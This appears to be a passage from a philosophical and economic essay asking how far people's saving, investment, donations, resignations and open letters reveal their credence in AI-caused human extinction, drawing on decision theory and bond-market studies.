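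For example, suppose Ruth can take a long trip this year if she gives up part of her pension. If AI wipes out humanity before she retires, going is worth 20 units more to her than saving. Otherwise, going leaves her 1 unit worse off. If her credence in extinction is 5%, the trip has an expected gain of 0.05 × 20 = 1 and an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so she goes. Now let k be 19 for extinction and 1 for survival. Multiplying each credence by its k gives 0.95 in both cases, so K is 1.9 and each credence becomes 50%. The gain is divided by 19, which reduces it to about 1.05 units, and the loss stays at 1. The expected gain is now about 0.53 and the expected loss 0.5, so she still goes. If the loss had been 1.1 units instead of 1, she would have stayed at home on both interpretations.

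The second interpretation need not describe Ruth as caring less about extinction. It only has to divide by 19 the differences in utility that her choices make within the extinction state. As Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy*, an interpreter can also add a constant to all the utilities in a state, as long as her choices don't affect which state obtains. So how terrible she thinks extinction is has no effect on whether she should take the trip.

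The Bolker-Jeffrey formula had a single adjustable number, and the best and worst outcomes Ruth considered possible limited its range. Here the interpreter chooses a separate factor for each state, so Ruth's credence in extinction can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, no matter how good or bad she considers the possible outcomes.

### Mr. Smith's bets

The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage, using the case of a Mr. Smith whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Offering Mr. Smith bets on the result may not reveal how likely he thinks she is to survive, because he loves her and money may not be worth the same to him if she dies. Savage replied that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along.

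In *Do bets reveal beliefs*, Baccelli (2015) considers several ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death, one of which is becoming more cautious about money. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to live or die, and his utility for a sum of money is the sum itself if she lives but its square root if she dies. He would rather bet $100 on an event that has a 10% chance and happens only if she lives than on her death, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. If the prize is $9, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. This switch violates Savage's axiom that the size of the prize shouldn't change which event someone prefers to bet on, so an interpreter would at least notice that something was wrong.

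In another version there is no such warning, and Mr. Smith would carry on after his wife's death but enjoy everything half as much. He still thinks she is equally likely to live or die, yet he bets as if she were twice as likely to live, and his choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms. An interpreter following Savage would therefore ascribe to him a credence of 2/3 that she will live, although his actual credence is 1/2.

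Savage's axioms require preferences to have the same pattern in every state, which is weaker than requiring utilities to be the same. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the difference in 1990 with an example about currencies, which Baccelli retells in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019). Suppose Ruth doesn't mind whether she gets a dollar if some event happens or a dollar if it doesn't. If we assume that dollars are worth the same to her either way, her credence in the event is 1/2. Now suppose that a dollar will buy one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. She is then indifferent between a euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. If we assume instead that euros are worth the same to her either way, her credence is 1/3. Her choices are the same in both cases, and the credences differ only because we assumed that a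 different currency had constant utility.

The economist Edi Karni calls the assumption of state-independent utility a convention with no implications for what people choose. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler had derived a version of Savage's theory in which utilities vary between events and the credences are not unique. They then looked to economic theory for a reason to select one set of credences. Baccelli concludes in his earlier paper that if Ruth's choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms and depend on what she would get if some event happened, we can infer only that her credence in the event is above zero. We can't even infer whether she thinks it more likely than some other event.

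For many purposes, this doesn't matter. Tsakas notes that all the interpretations predict the same bets, so an economist who only wants to predict bets can use whichever is most convenient. Tsakas and Baccelli both assume that people have actual beliefs that their bets may fail to reveal. An interpretivist who counts only choices can't assume this about Ruth.

### When nothing matters in a state

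Baccelli's most extreme case is the one most like extinction. Mr. Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that no amount of money would matter to him, so he won't give up a cent for a prize he would receive only if she died. An interpreter following Savage would infer that he is certain she will live, even if he thinks she has a 50% chance of dying. In Baccelli's political example, someone asks a local expert who will win an election in a remote country. He doesn't realize that she regards one candidate's victory as such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any winnings if it happened. Her bets therefore won't show that she expects that candidate to win.

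An event is null for a person if she is indifferent between any two options that differ only in what happens if the event occurs. Her indifference can have two explanations, and her choices are the same under both. Baccelli calls the event cognitively null if she is indifferent because she gives it no credence, and conatively null if she is indifferent because nothing she could get would matter to her if it occurred.

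With extinction, it isn't grief that makes payoffs worthless, since there is nobody left to receive them. Suppose that an option affects neither the risk of extinction nor how things go for Ruth if extinction happens. Let *p* be her credence in extinction, E its utility, and V the expected utility of the option if humanity survives. Then:

Expected utility of the option = p × E + (1 − p) × V

The first term is the same for all her options of this kind, and each option's V is multiplied by the same positive number, 1 − *p*. She should therefore choose the option with the highest V, whether *p* is 1% or 99%. The interpreter can attribute either credence to her without adjusting her utilities. If Ruth spends an hour comparing pension funds that would pay out only once it was settled whether the catastrophe would happen, the fund she picks is no evidence of how likely she thinks the catastrophe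 is.

Many other choices are uninformative for a different reason. If Ruth would enjoy soup more than salad for lunch today, the difference in enjoyment would be the same even if AI were going to kill everyone in ten years. When her choice doesn't affect the risk of extinction, it bears on her credence in extinction only if extinction changes how much better one option is than the other. Taking the trip instead of saving meets this condition, because she would enjoy the trip before the catastrophe and the pension would come too late.

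### Methods that would work for Mr. Smith

Economists have proposed ways to separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities. In the approach that Baccelli favors, due to Karni and David Schmeidler, an interpreter starts with Mr. Smith's ordinary choices, which reveal the product of credence and utility for each outcome. The interpreter then asks him to compare hypothetical lotteries with stated probabilities, such as an even chance of "my wife has lived and I have $50" and "my wife has died and I have $100." Mr. Smith's answers reveal his utilities, because they depend on the stated probabilities and not on his own credences. The interpreter can then divide the products by the utilities to get the credences. This works even if Mr. Smith would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death, provided that his preferences in the two exercises agree about what is better within each state.

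Whether choices are guaranteed to yield unique credences depends on the axiom system. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, a system from 1981 provides this guarantee, but one that Karni and Schmeidler developed with Karl Vind in 1983 does not, and it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. Even the 1981 system may assign different credences than the standard theorems do to someone whose preferences look state-independent.

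The larger problem is that the method needs some preferences that no choice can reveal. Mr. Smith must compare a lottery in which his wife has a 90% chance of living with one in which she has a 20% chance. But anyone making an actual choice about money has only one credence in her survival, and must use it to evaluate both options. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must go beyond choices in some similar way. And if nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after his wife's death, the method can show that this is why he ignores bets on her death, but not how likely he thinks her death is. The same would be true of Ruth if nothing she could get would matter to her after extinction.

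Tsakas's own method uses only real bets. In his example, a man is paralyzed and his wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money were worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery would be 90%. But money may be worth less to her if he stays paralyzed, so Tsakas adds a second uncertainty, called a proxy. The man enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once it is clear whether he has recovered, his wife no longer cares which he got, so bets about the drug reveal her conditional credences accurately. Suppose her credence that he got the drug is 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. Weighted by her credences in recovery and non-recovery, these must average 50%, so her credence in recovery is 25% (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5). She therefore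 thinks there is a 5% chance that he gets the placebo and recovers, and a 45% chance that he gets it and stays paralyzed. Her credence that he would recover without the drug is 5/50, or 10%.

A proxy for extinction is easy to think of but would not help the interpreter. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an AI safety laboratory receives a large grant, with the result kept secret. The interpreter would then need Ruth's credence that the laboratory got the money, on the supposition that humanity has died out. To find it, he would have to offer her bets that pay only after everyone is dead, and she has no reason to prefer one such bet to another. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* instead identifies bets whose holder would be equally well off whatever happened. A bet can do this by paying more where money is worth less, but no payment would leave Ruth as well off after human extinction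 as she would be without it.

### Saving and impatience

Ruth's choices between spending and saving do depend on how likely she thinks extinction is, because extinction would take away only the later benefits. They also depend on how impatient she is. Suppose that she values an enjoyment a year from now 5% less than the same enjoyment today, and that each further year takes another 5% off. If her impatience reduces the value of a later benefit by a fraction *d* each year, and she expects a yearly risk *h* of catastrophe, then a benefit in *t* years is worth

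(1 − d)^t × (1 − h)^t

times as much as the same benefit today. Her saving depends only on the product of 1 − *d* and 1 − *h*, which in this case is 0.95. She might expect no catastrophe and be impatient, with *d* at 5%. Or she might be perfectly patient and expect a 5% risk each year. In that case, the chance that humanity lasts 20 years is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so her credence in a catastrophe within 20 years is about 64%. The two explanations can also share the 5% between them:

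| Credence in catastrophe within 20 years | Yearly risk | Yearly impatience |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.26% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 64% | 5% | 0% |

To move Ruth's credence from 5% to 30%, the interpreter only has to assume she is a little more patient. Both levels of impatience are ordinary, so the interpreter doesn't have to give her strange desires. Looking at how she times unpleasant things wouldn't help, because impatience and the risk of catastrophe both give her a reason to put off having a tooth out.

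The calculation assumes that Ruth can't die of anything else, that her impatience and the yearly risk are constant, that saving doesn't affect the risk, and that her savings are worthless to her if the catastrophe comes. It also discounts enjoyment rather than dollars. If she expects to be richer later, an extra dollar will probably mean less to her then, giving her another reason to spend now. Suppose she also has a 1% yearly chance of dying of something else, and cares only about what she can spend herself. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then at most about 4%, and her credence in a catastrophe within 20 years is at most 56%. But she has two children, and if she is saving partly for them, her savings would keep some of their value after her own death. An interpreter therefore has to know what the money is for before he can correct for ordinary mortality. Any attempt to infer expectations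 of catastrophe from savings or interest rates faces the same difficulty.

### Paying to prevent it

Preventive choices are more directly about extinction. Suppose Ruth considers giving money to an organization that tries to make AI safer. The value of her gift is roughly

her credence in catastrophe × the share of the risk that the gift removes × how much worse catastrophe is than survival

A credence of 30% therefore justifies the same gift as a credence of 5% if the donor considers the stakes a sixth as large, or thinks the gift removes a sixth as large a share of the risk. If she gives nothing, she may think that catastrophe is unlikely, that it is likely but a donation wouldn't help, or that it matters less than other things she could pay for.

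An interpreter might be able to separate these by watching enough preventive choices. The economist Jacques Drèze argued from the 1960s on that choices reveal a person's credence in an event precisely when she can influence whether it happens. The earlier numbers show why this could work. Suppose Ruth can leave the risk of extinction at 5% or lower it to 4%. If she leaves it alone, multiplying her credence in extinction by 19 gives extinction and survival weights of 0.95 each, which add up to 1.9. If she lowers it, the weights are 0.76 and 0.96, which add up to 1.72. To turn the weights into credences, the interpreter must divide by a different total for each option, and that can change which option has the higher expected utility. The rescaling didn't change the predicted choice about the trip, but it may lead to a wrong prediction here.

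Baccelli's later paper proves a version of Drèze's result: if a person can influence the states in enough independent ways, only one set of credences fits her choices. He assumes, among other things, that the way she exerts this influence does not in itself affect her utility, and that her utility for a payoff may depend on the state but not on which option produced it. He also shows that credences can be identified without such influence under some alternatives to expected utility theory, such as one on which people have several probability functions and judge each option by the one least favorable to it. But if someone maximizes ordinary expected utility and cannot influence the states, her choices cannot single out one set of credences.

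Baccelli's proof also requires that payoffs matter to the person in every state, and he acknowledges that his solutions do little for null events. The approach therefore fails for extinction. Suppose extinction would be equally bad whatever Ruth had done beforehand, and set its utility at 0. The expected utility of each option is then her credence in survival if she takes it, multiplied by the option's expected utility given survival. An interpreter can multiply her credence in survival by the same number for every option, and the same options will still maximize her expected utility.

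For example, Ruth might think that some measure would raise humanity's chance of survival from 95% to 96%. She would pay exactly as much for it if she thought it would raise the chance from 50% to about 50.5%, because the proportional improvement is the same. Both interpretations can give her the same utilities, so knowing exactly how bad she thinks extinction is wouldn't help the interpreter choose between them. They differ on how effective she thinks the measure is, since it removes a fifth of the risk on the first and about 1% on the second. At best, then, her preventive choices fix the ratios between her credences in survival under different options. To work out her credence in extinction from those ratios, the interpreter has to know how effective she thinks at least one of the options is, which is another of her beliefs.

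### The bubble puzzle

So far, the interpreter has changed Ruth's credence in extinction but little else about how she pictures the world. In *Representational Scepticism* (2016), the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams considers much more drastic reinterpretations. The paper develops Lewis's twisting argument, in which an interpreter moves credence between worlds where a person does the same things and has the same evidence, and adjusts the utilities to compensate.

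In one example, Karl sees a box of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, and the notes fly up to where he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that Karl wants to be rich and believes that hitting the seesaw will get him the money. A rival interpretation also explains why he hits it. On this interpretation, Karl is nearly certain that the world behaves normally only within a few hundred miles of him. He wants to be rich in a world like that, and doesn't care what he has in a normal one.

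Williams generalizes this by defining a person's bubble as the smallest part of the world that settles what evidence she receives and what she does. For every world that Ruth considers possible, there is another with an exact copy of her bubble and nothing outside it. No evidence she could have or action she could take distinguishes the two, so they belong to the same group. Williams proves that an interpreter can redistribute credence within a group in any way and still fit everything Ruth is disposed to choose, provided he adjusts the utilities to match.

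One way to do this is to put all of a group's credence on the world with nothing outside the bubble. Another is to spread the credence evenly over the group and give every world in it the group's average utility. Under the second method, Ruth would have no particular confidence in anything beyond her surroundings and would not care about any of it, but she would behave exactly as she does now.

The representation theorems don't rule this out, because they start from preferences between arbitrary propositions, including ones nobody can choose between, such as whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies. How large her bubble is depends on what counts as her evidence and her actions. It stretches across vast distances if she is looking at the stars and the stars themselves are part of her evidence, but it may not extend beyond her own body and mind if her evidence is only how things look to her. Chalmers,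 in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, agrees that the indeterminacy would be unacceptable, though he thinks interpretivists can avoid it more easily than Williams does.

Williams doesn't discuss human extinction, but his argument extends to the possibility that AI wipes out humanity after Ruth has died. Each group contains worlds where this happens and worlds where it doesn't, and the interpreter can assign all of each group's credence to either kind. Her credence that humanity will die out after her death could then be anything from 0 to 1, even if she gave half her salary to protect future generations, because the interpreter would assign a higher utility to all the worlds where she donates, as if she wanted to give the money away for its own sake.

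The argument also applies to the difference between "everyone dies" and "I die." If a catastrophe killed everyone at the same instant and without warning, Ruth's evidence and actions up to that moment could be the same as if she alone had died of a stroke. We can't tell the two apart from her saving, because she loses her retirement either way. Life insurance seems more promising, since a policy would help her children only if they outlived her. Suppose her credence is 1% that she will die this year and her children will survive, and 0.1% that everyone will die. A policy is worth 10,000 units to her in the first case and nothing in the second. Its expected benefit is 100 units, so she buys it if the premium costs her less than that.

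The interpreter can now swap both her credences and her utilities. She would then give a 1% chance to everyone's dying and 0.1% to dying alone, and value the policy at 10,000 units only if nobody is left to claim on it. The expected benefit is still 100 units. This preference would be bizarre, but no choice she could make would rule it out. If the catastrophe had taken weeks, she would have seen other people dying, and the interpreter could not have made the swap.

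## What do people do about AI catastrophe, and which credences fit what they do?

An interpreter can assume that people want ordinary things, like money in old age and a future for their children, rather than bizarre ones, like life insurance that pays out only when nobody is left to claim it. What people do about AI catastrophe then rules out some credences, though few for most people. The evidence includes how much people save, what investors pay for bonds, and what AI researchers give up to warn the public. This is far less than the complete record that the representation theorems assume, so evidence from further choices might rule out more credences.

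### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

During the Cold War, the economist Joel Slemrod studied a similar question, whether fear of nuclear war reduced saving in the United States. Someone who expects a war has less reason to save for retirement. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he reported that all his tests supported a large and statistically significant effect, though he did not consider them conclusive. In the published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added several measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of saving. One was the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which represents the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' judgment of how close the world is to catastrophe. The clock's hands moved only every few years, so anything else that affected saving in the same years could have produced the result.

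Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared nineteen mostly rich countries between 1981 and 1984. According to the working paper, he measured each country's fear of war from Gallup surveys. With other determinants of saving held constant, a 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. Even if the 10 percent means percentage points, this effect is suspiciously large. If only the additional worriers saved less, each would have had to cut saving by about 41% of income. Perhaps everyone else in those countries was more worried too, or the countries differed in some other way that affects saving.

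Russett and Slemrod came closer to measuring individual credences in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Using telephone surveys from April and October 1990, they found that people who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings. This held after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

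Still, Russett and Slemrod sorted people by what they said about war and then compared how much they saved, and did not infer anyone's credence from her saving. Someone who knew only that a respondent had saved little could not tell whether she feared a war, was impatient, or had had a bad year. She might also expect to survive a war but think inflation would wipe out her savings, which would give her the same reason to spend now as someone who expected to die.

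The surveys give some evidence that people who fear a catastrophe save less. If that is also true of people who fear an AI catastrophe, Ruth's steady pension contributions are weak evidence that she does not expect one soon.

### Why fast growth and extinction both raise interest rates

If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders, so interest rates might reveal what savers expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply this reasoning to aligned AI, which they define as making the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which they define as causing human extinction. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean less to her then, and someone who expects to be dead has little reason to save either. Either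 expectation would therefore raise interest rates if enough people held it.

In the simplest model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + g/σ

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. The rate at which people discount the future, ρ, includes their impatience and the yearly risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%. The interest rate is then 2% if consumption grows by 1% a year, and 31% if it grows by 30%.

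A yearly extinction risk of 5% would add about 5 percentage points to ρ and raise the 2% rate to about 7%. Growth of 6% a year with no extinction risk would also give 7%, as would growth of 3% if σ were 0.5. An economist who sees a rate of 7% therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction. Chow and colleagues describe some exceptions. For example, if new products keep extra spending as valuable as ever, growth doesn't raise interest rates, but extinction risk still does. An interpreter could use this difference to tell the two expectations apart only if he knew what people will want to buy in a transformed economy.

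Chow and colleagues also used inflation-linked bonds and long-term forecasts covering 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. In an earlier forum post, they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and argued that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in that time or markets are badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

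A low interest rate limits how likely investors can think extinction is only if there is also a limit on how uncertain they are about their future incomes. Suppose the real rate on a 30-year bond is 2.5%. If investors have no impatience and expect no growth, the formula implies that they put the risk of extinction at 2.5% a year, or 53% over 30 years. Any impatience or expected growth lowers that figure, but uncertainty raises it, because people who are unsure how well off they will be save more as a precaution, which pushes interest rates down. Investors who were uncertain enough could accept a rate of 2.5% while thinking extinction more likely than 53%.

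Even a precise limit would apply to investors as a group and not to Ruth, whose pension is far too small to affect the rate. In the standard model, where people can trade claims on every eventuality, every investor is marginal, meaning just willing to buy or sell a little more at the current price. An investor who fears extinction spends more now and saves less, which makes an extra dollar later more valuable to her if she survives. She stops cutting her savings when that added value makes up for the chance that she won't survive. She and an investor who thinks extinction impossible can therefore both be content with a rate of 2.5%. We can't tell them apart by the interest rate, though we might by how much each has saved.

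### Bond yields when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies changes in beliefs rather than their levels. The July 2026 version examines yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures. The simple model predicts that yields would have risen if the releases led investors to expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

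To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Within 15 trading days on either side of the releases, long-term yields fell more than they usually did around the random dates, even after a correction for the number of bonds tested. The fall was not unusually large with a window of 30 days. They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later around that time. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, so investors seem to have been reacting to news about AI.

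It is much harder to say what investors came to believe. Using a simplified model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability they gave to an "extreme outcome" by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome can be an existential disaster or a world so rich that nobody needs money, because a bond is worthless to its owner in both. Thirty declines of 0.098 points add up to about 2.9 points. So if the fall in this probability were the whole explanation, and the probability never rose between releases, investors must have started out giving extreme outcomes a chance of at least 2.9% a year. Andrews and Farboodi call the belief changes the model requires quite large.

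They tested whether extreme outcomes were the whole explanation by comparing the prices of ordinary government bonds with those of inflation-protected ones that mature on the same day. Both kinds are worthless if humanity has died out by then, so the probability of extinction cancels out of the ratio between their prices, just as Ruth's credence canceled out when she compared pension funds. The ratio still changed around the time of the releases, at least for bonds with nine or more years to run. So investors must have changed their minds about something other than extreme outcomes, perhaps long-run inflation.

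In other models, yields can fall while growth speeds up. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. This can happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off. Howard Kung and colleagues have suggested that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found a similar fall in the yields of highly rated corporate bonds, which is harder to explain that way. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed AI models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

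Technology companies' spending is another possible signal. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. This suggests that the firms' managers expect very large profits if things go well, but they could still be quite worried about catastrophe. If an investment repays three times its cost when there is no catastrophe and nothing when there is one, it is worth making at any credence in catastrophe below two thirds, as long as the investment doesn't affect the risk.

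### Paying 1% of a year's income

Payments to prevent a catastrophe seem more informative than saving or investment. Imagine a measure that would halve the risk of AI catastrophe, and suppose that 1% of a year's income is the most Ruth would pay for it. Let *p* be her credence in catastrophe without the measure, and let V be the value she places on avoiding catastrophe, in years of income. At the most she would pay, the cost equals the expected benefit:

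0.01 = p × 0.5 × V

Ruth's credence is 2% if V is 1 and 0.02% if V is 100. A hundred years' income is more than she will ever earn, but the figure still makes sense as a rate of exchange, because it means she would give up 1% of a year's income to lower the probability of catastrophe by one in ten thousand.

This assumes that Ruth is sure the measure would work. If she thinks it has only a 10% chance of working and would otherwise do nothing, her credence in catastrophe must be ten times as high to justify the same payment.

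| Chance that the measure works | V = 1 year's income | V = 10 years' | V = 100 years' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | impossible | 20% | 2% |

The impossible entry would require a credence of 200%. So if Ruth pays 1% of her income, the interpreter can rule out that she both gives the measure a 1% chance of working and values avoiding catastrophe at one year's income. But he can't rule out either of the credences her friends suggested. With V at 10, her credence is 5% if she gives the measure a 4% chance of working, and 30% if she gives it a chance of about 0.7%. Few people have an opinion about AI policy precise enough to distinguish 4% from 0.7%.

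Economic theory doesn't supply a standard value for V either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much existential risk would be acceptable in exchange for faster growth, and the results are extremely sensitive to how risk-averse people are. In such models, the more risk-averse a person is, the less she gains from extra consumption as she grows richer, so the less risk she should accept for an AI boom. The paper concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, even under conservative assumptions. An interpreter could take low spending as a sign that most people's credences are much lower than is reasonable by the paper's standards. But he could equally well conclude that people are worried and each is leaving the problem to someone else.

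If Ruth gave 1% of her income to an AI safety organization, she might remove a hundred-millionth of the risk. Even if she were certain of catastrophe, that gift would be worth making only if she valued avoiding it at a million years' income or more. If she cares mainly about herself and her family, then her giving nothing fits every credence from 0 to 1. The same is true if she doesn't write to her representative or read up on AI policy. This illustrates the gap that arises because people face few informative choices. Her response to a real offer to halve the risk for 1% of her income would at least rule out some combinations of credence and utility, but no one can make that offer.

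### A resignation and a letter

AI researchers have more opportunities than Ruth to act on their credences, and some have given up money to do so. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

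At least three things other than a high credence in catastrophe could have led Coxon to give up his shares. One is credibility. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which may have made people who distrust warnings from company insiders more willing to believe him. If he thought his warning would be much more effective without the shares, giving them up could make sense even at a modest credence.

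Coxon may also have resigned because he did not want to take part. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he had at first decided only to leave, and remembered thinking, "I can't be part of this anymore." Many people would refuse to help with a project that they thought had a 1% chance of killing everyone. Someone with that attitude might resign whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. Coxon may also have disliked working under the pressure to race that he described. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors but was worried that it would.

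One colleague who stayed was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In a public reply quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic stay because they "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves."

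Suppose two Anthropic researchers both want to prevent an AI catastrophe. One thinks that staying at the company would lower the risk from 10.01% to 10%, and the other thinks that leaving would. The first should stay and the second should leave. The same is true if the figures are 90.01% and 90%, because each choice depends on how much it would change the risk. We can therefore infer from their careers which option each considers safer, but almost nothing about how likely each thinks a catastrophe is. Even the inference about which option they consider safer is uncertain, because Anthropic pays its researchers and their work is interesting, so a researcher might stay despite thinking that leaving would make the world slightly safer.

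People give up less by signing a letter than by resigning. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number soon passed 1,200. The letter warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but it did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

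Most signatories took little risk with their careers. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed agreement. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. When signing carries almost no risk, it makes sense for anyone who thinks the letter is even slightly more likely to do good than harm.

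The signatories also signed for different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Dawn Song of Meta stressed that AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Laura Weidinger compared AI to electricity and wanted society to introduce it deliberately. A person could sign for any of these reasons without believing that AI might kill everyone. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the letter partly because people could sign it without endorsing any particular view of the risks.

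A researcher who signs the letter and keeps building AI may still be really frightened of it. According to the letter, each company is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A researcher can want every company to slow down and still think that nothing would improve if only his own did. He may also prefer a slower race for commercial reasons, for instance because his company is spending heavily to keep up. His signature and his daily work are therefore compatible with both a low credence in catastrophe and a very high one.

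### Which credences are left

Ruth's pension contributions place an upper limit on her credence in catastrophe, if her preferences are ordinary. Suppose she will retire in 25 years and her pension earns 4% a year above inflation, so that each dollar she pays in becomes about $2.67. If she is not impatient, and a dollar in retirement is worth as much to her as a dollar now, paying in makes sense only if her credence in a catastrophe before she retires is below about 62%. If her employer matches each dollar, the limit rises to about 81%. If she would otherwise be poor in old age, so that a dollar then is worth three times as much to her as a dollar now, the limit is about 87% even without the match. Impatience would lower these limits. There is no such limit if her employer enrolled her automatically and she has never thought about the pension.

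So for a typical person who saves on purpose, the behavior rules out near certainty that a catastrophe is coming within a few decades. It sets no lower limit, since everything Ruth does would make sense if she gave AI catastrophe no chance. It also sets no limit on her credence in a catastrophe that comes after she has spent her pension. Credences of 5% and 30% both easily fit her behavior.

A worried specialist's choices can instead set a lower limit on his credence. A researcher might give up shares worth five years' income because he thinks that resigning in public will remove a ten-thousandth of the risk. If he valued avoiding catastrophe at a hundred years' income, the expected benefit would be at most a hundredth of a year's income, so his decision would make no sense even if he were certain of catastrophe. To explain it as an attempt at prevention, the interpreter has to suppose that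 he cares a great deal about other people. His credence must be at least 5% if he values avoiding catastrophe at a million years' income, or at least 0.5% if he values it at ten million.

If the researcher simply refuses to take part in something dangerous, even these limits no longer apply, and the interpreter can infer only that his credence is above the level of danger he will tolerate. There is no useful upper limit. A researcher who speaks out to prevent a catastrophe can't be certain that it will happen whatever anyone does, but he can think it 95% likely and still consider the remaining chance worth giving up five years' income for.

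## Do hypothetical choices and spoken probabilities narrow the range?

Nobody can offer Ruth a measure that would halve the risk of AI catastrophe, but there may still be a fact about whether she would accept one. Interpretivists usually count what a person is disposed to do as well as what she does. Ruth and her neighbor Helen have both done nothing about AI, yet Ruth might be willing to give up a month's salary for such a measure and Helen only a day's. Those dispositions could rule out some of the credences that fit what each has done. Both women can also say, without any such offer, how likely they think a catastrophe is.

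### Changed options and changed evidence

In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott distinguishes two kinds of hypothetical choice. One is what a person would choose if her options were different, such as which pension fund Ruth would pick if her employer offered only two. The other is what she would do if her evidence were different, such as whether she would stop paying into her pension after reading that an AI system had seized control of a power grid. Economists use the first kind in revealed preference theory, where they infer preferences from choices. On this theory, Ruth prefers A to B if she would choose A when A and B were her only options.

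Lewis considered only the hypothetical choices Karl would make with different evidence. In 1974 he required Karl's attitudes to make sense of what Karl does, and in 1980 he added that they must make sense of what Karl would have done after different experiences. Elliott thinks this fits the rest of Lewis's theory, which identifies beliefs by their typical causes and effects. A change in Karl's options affects his decision only if he learns of it, so it matters to Lewis's interpreter only as a change in Karl's evidence.

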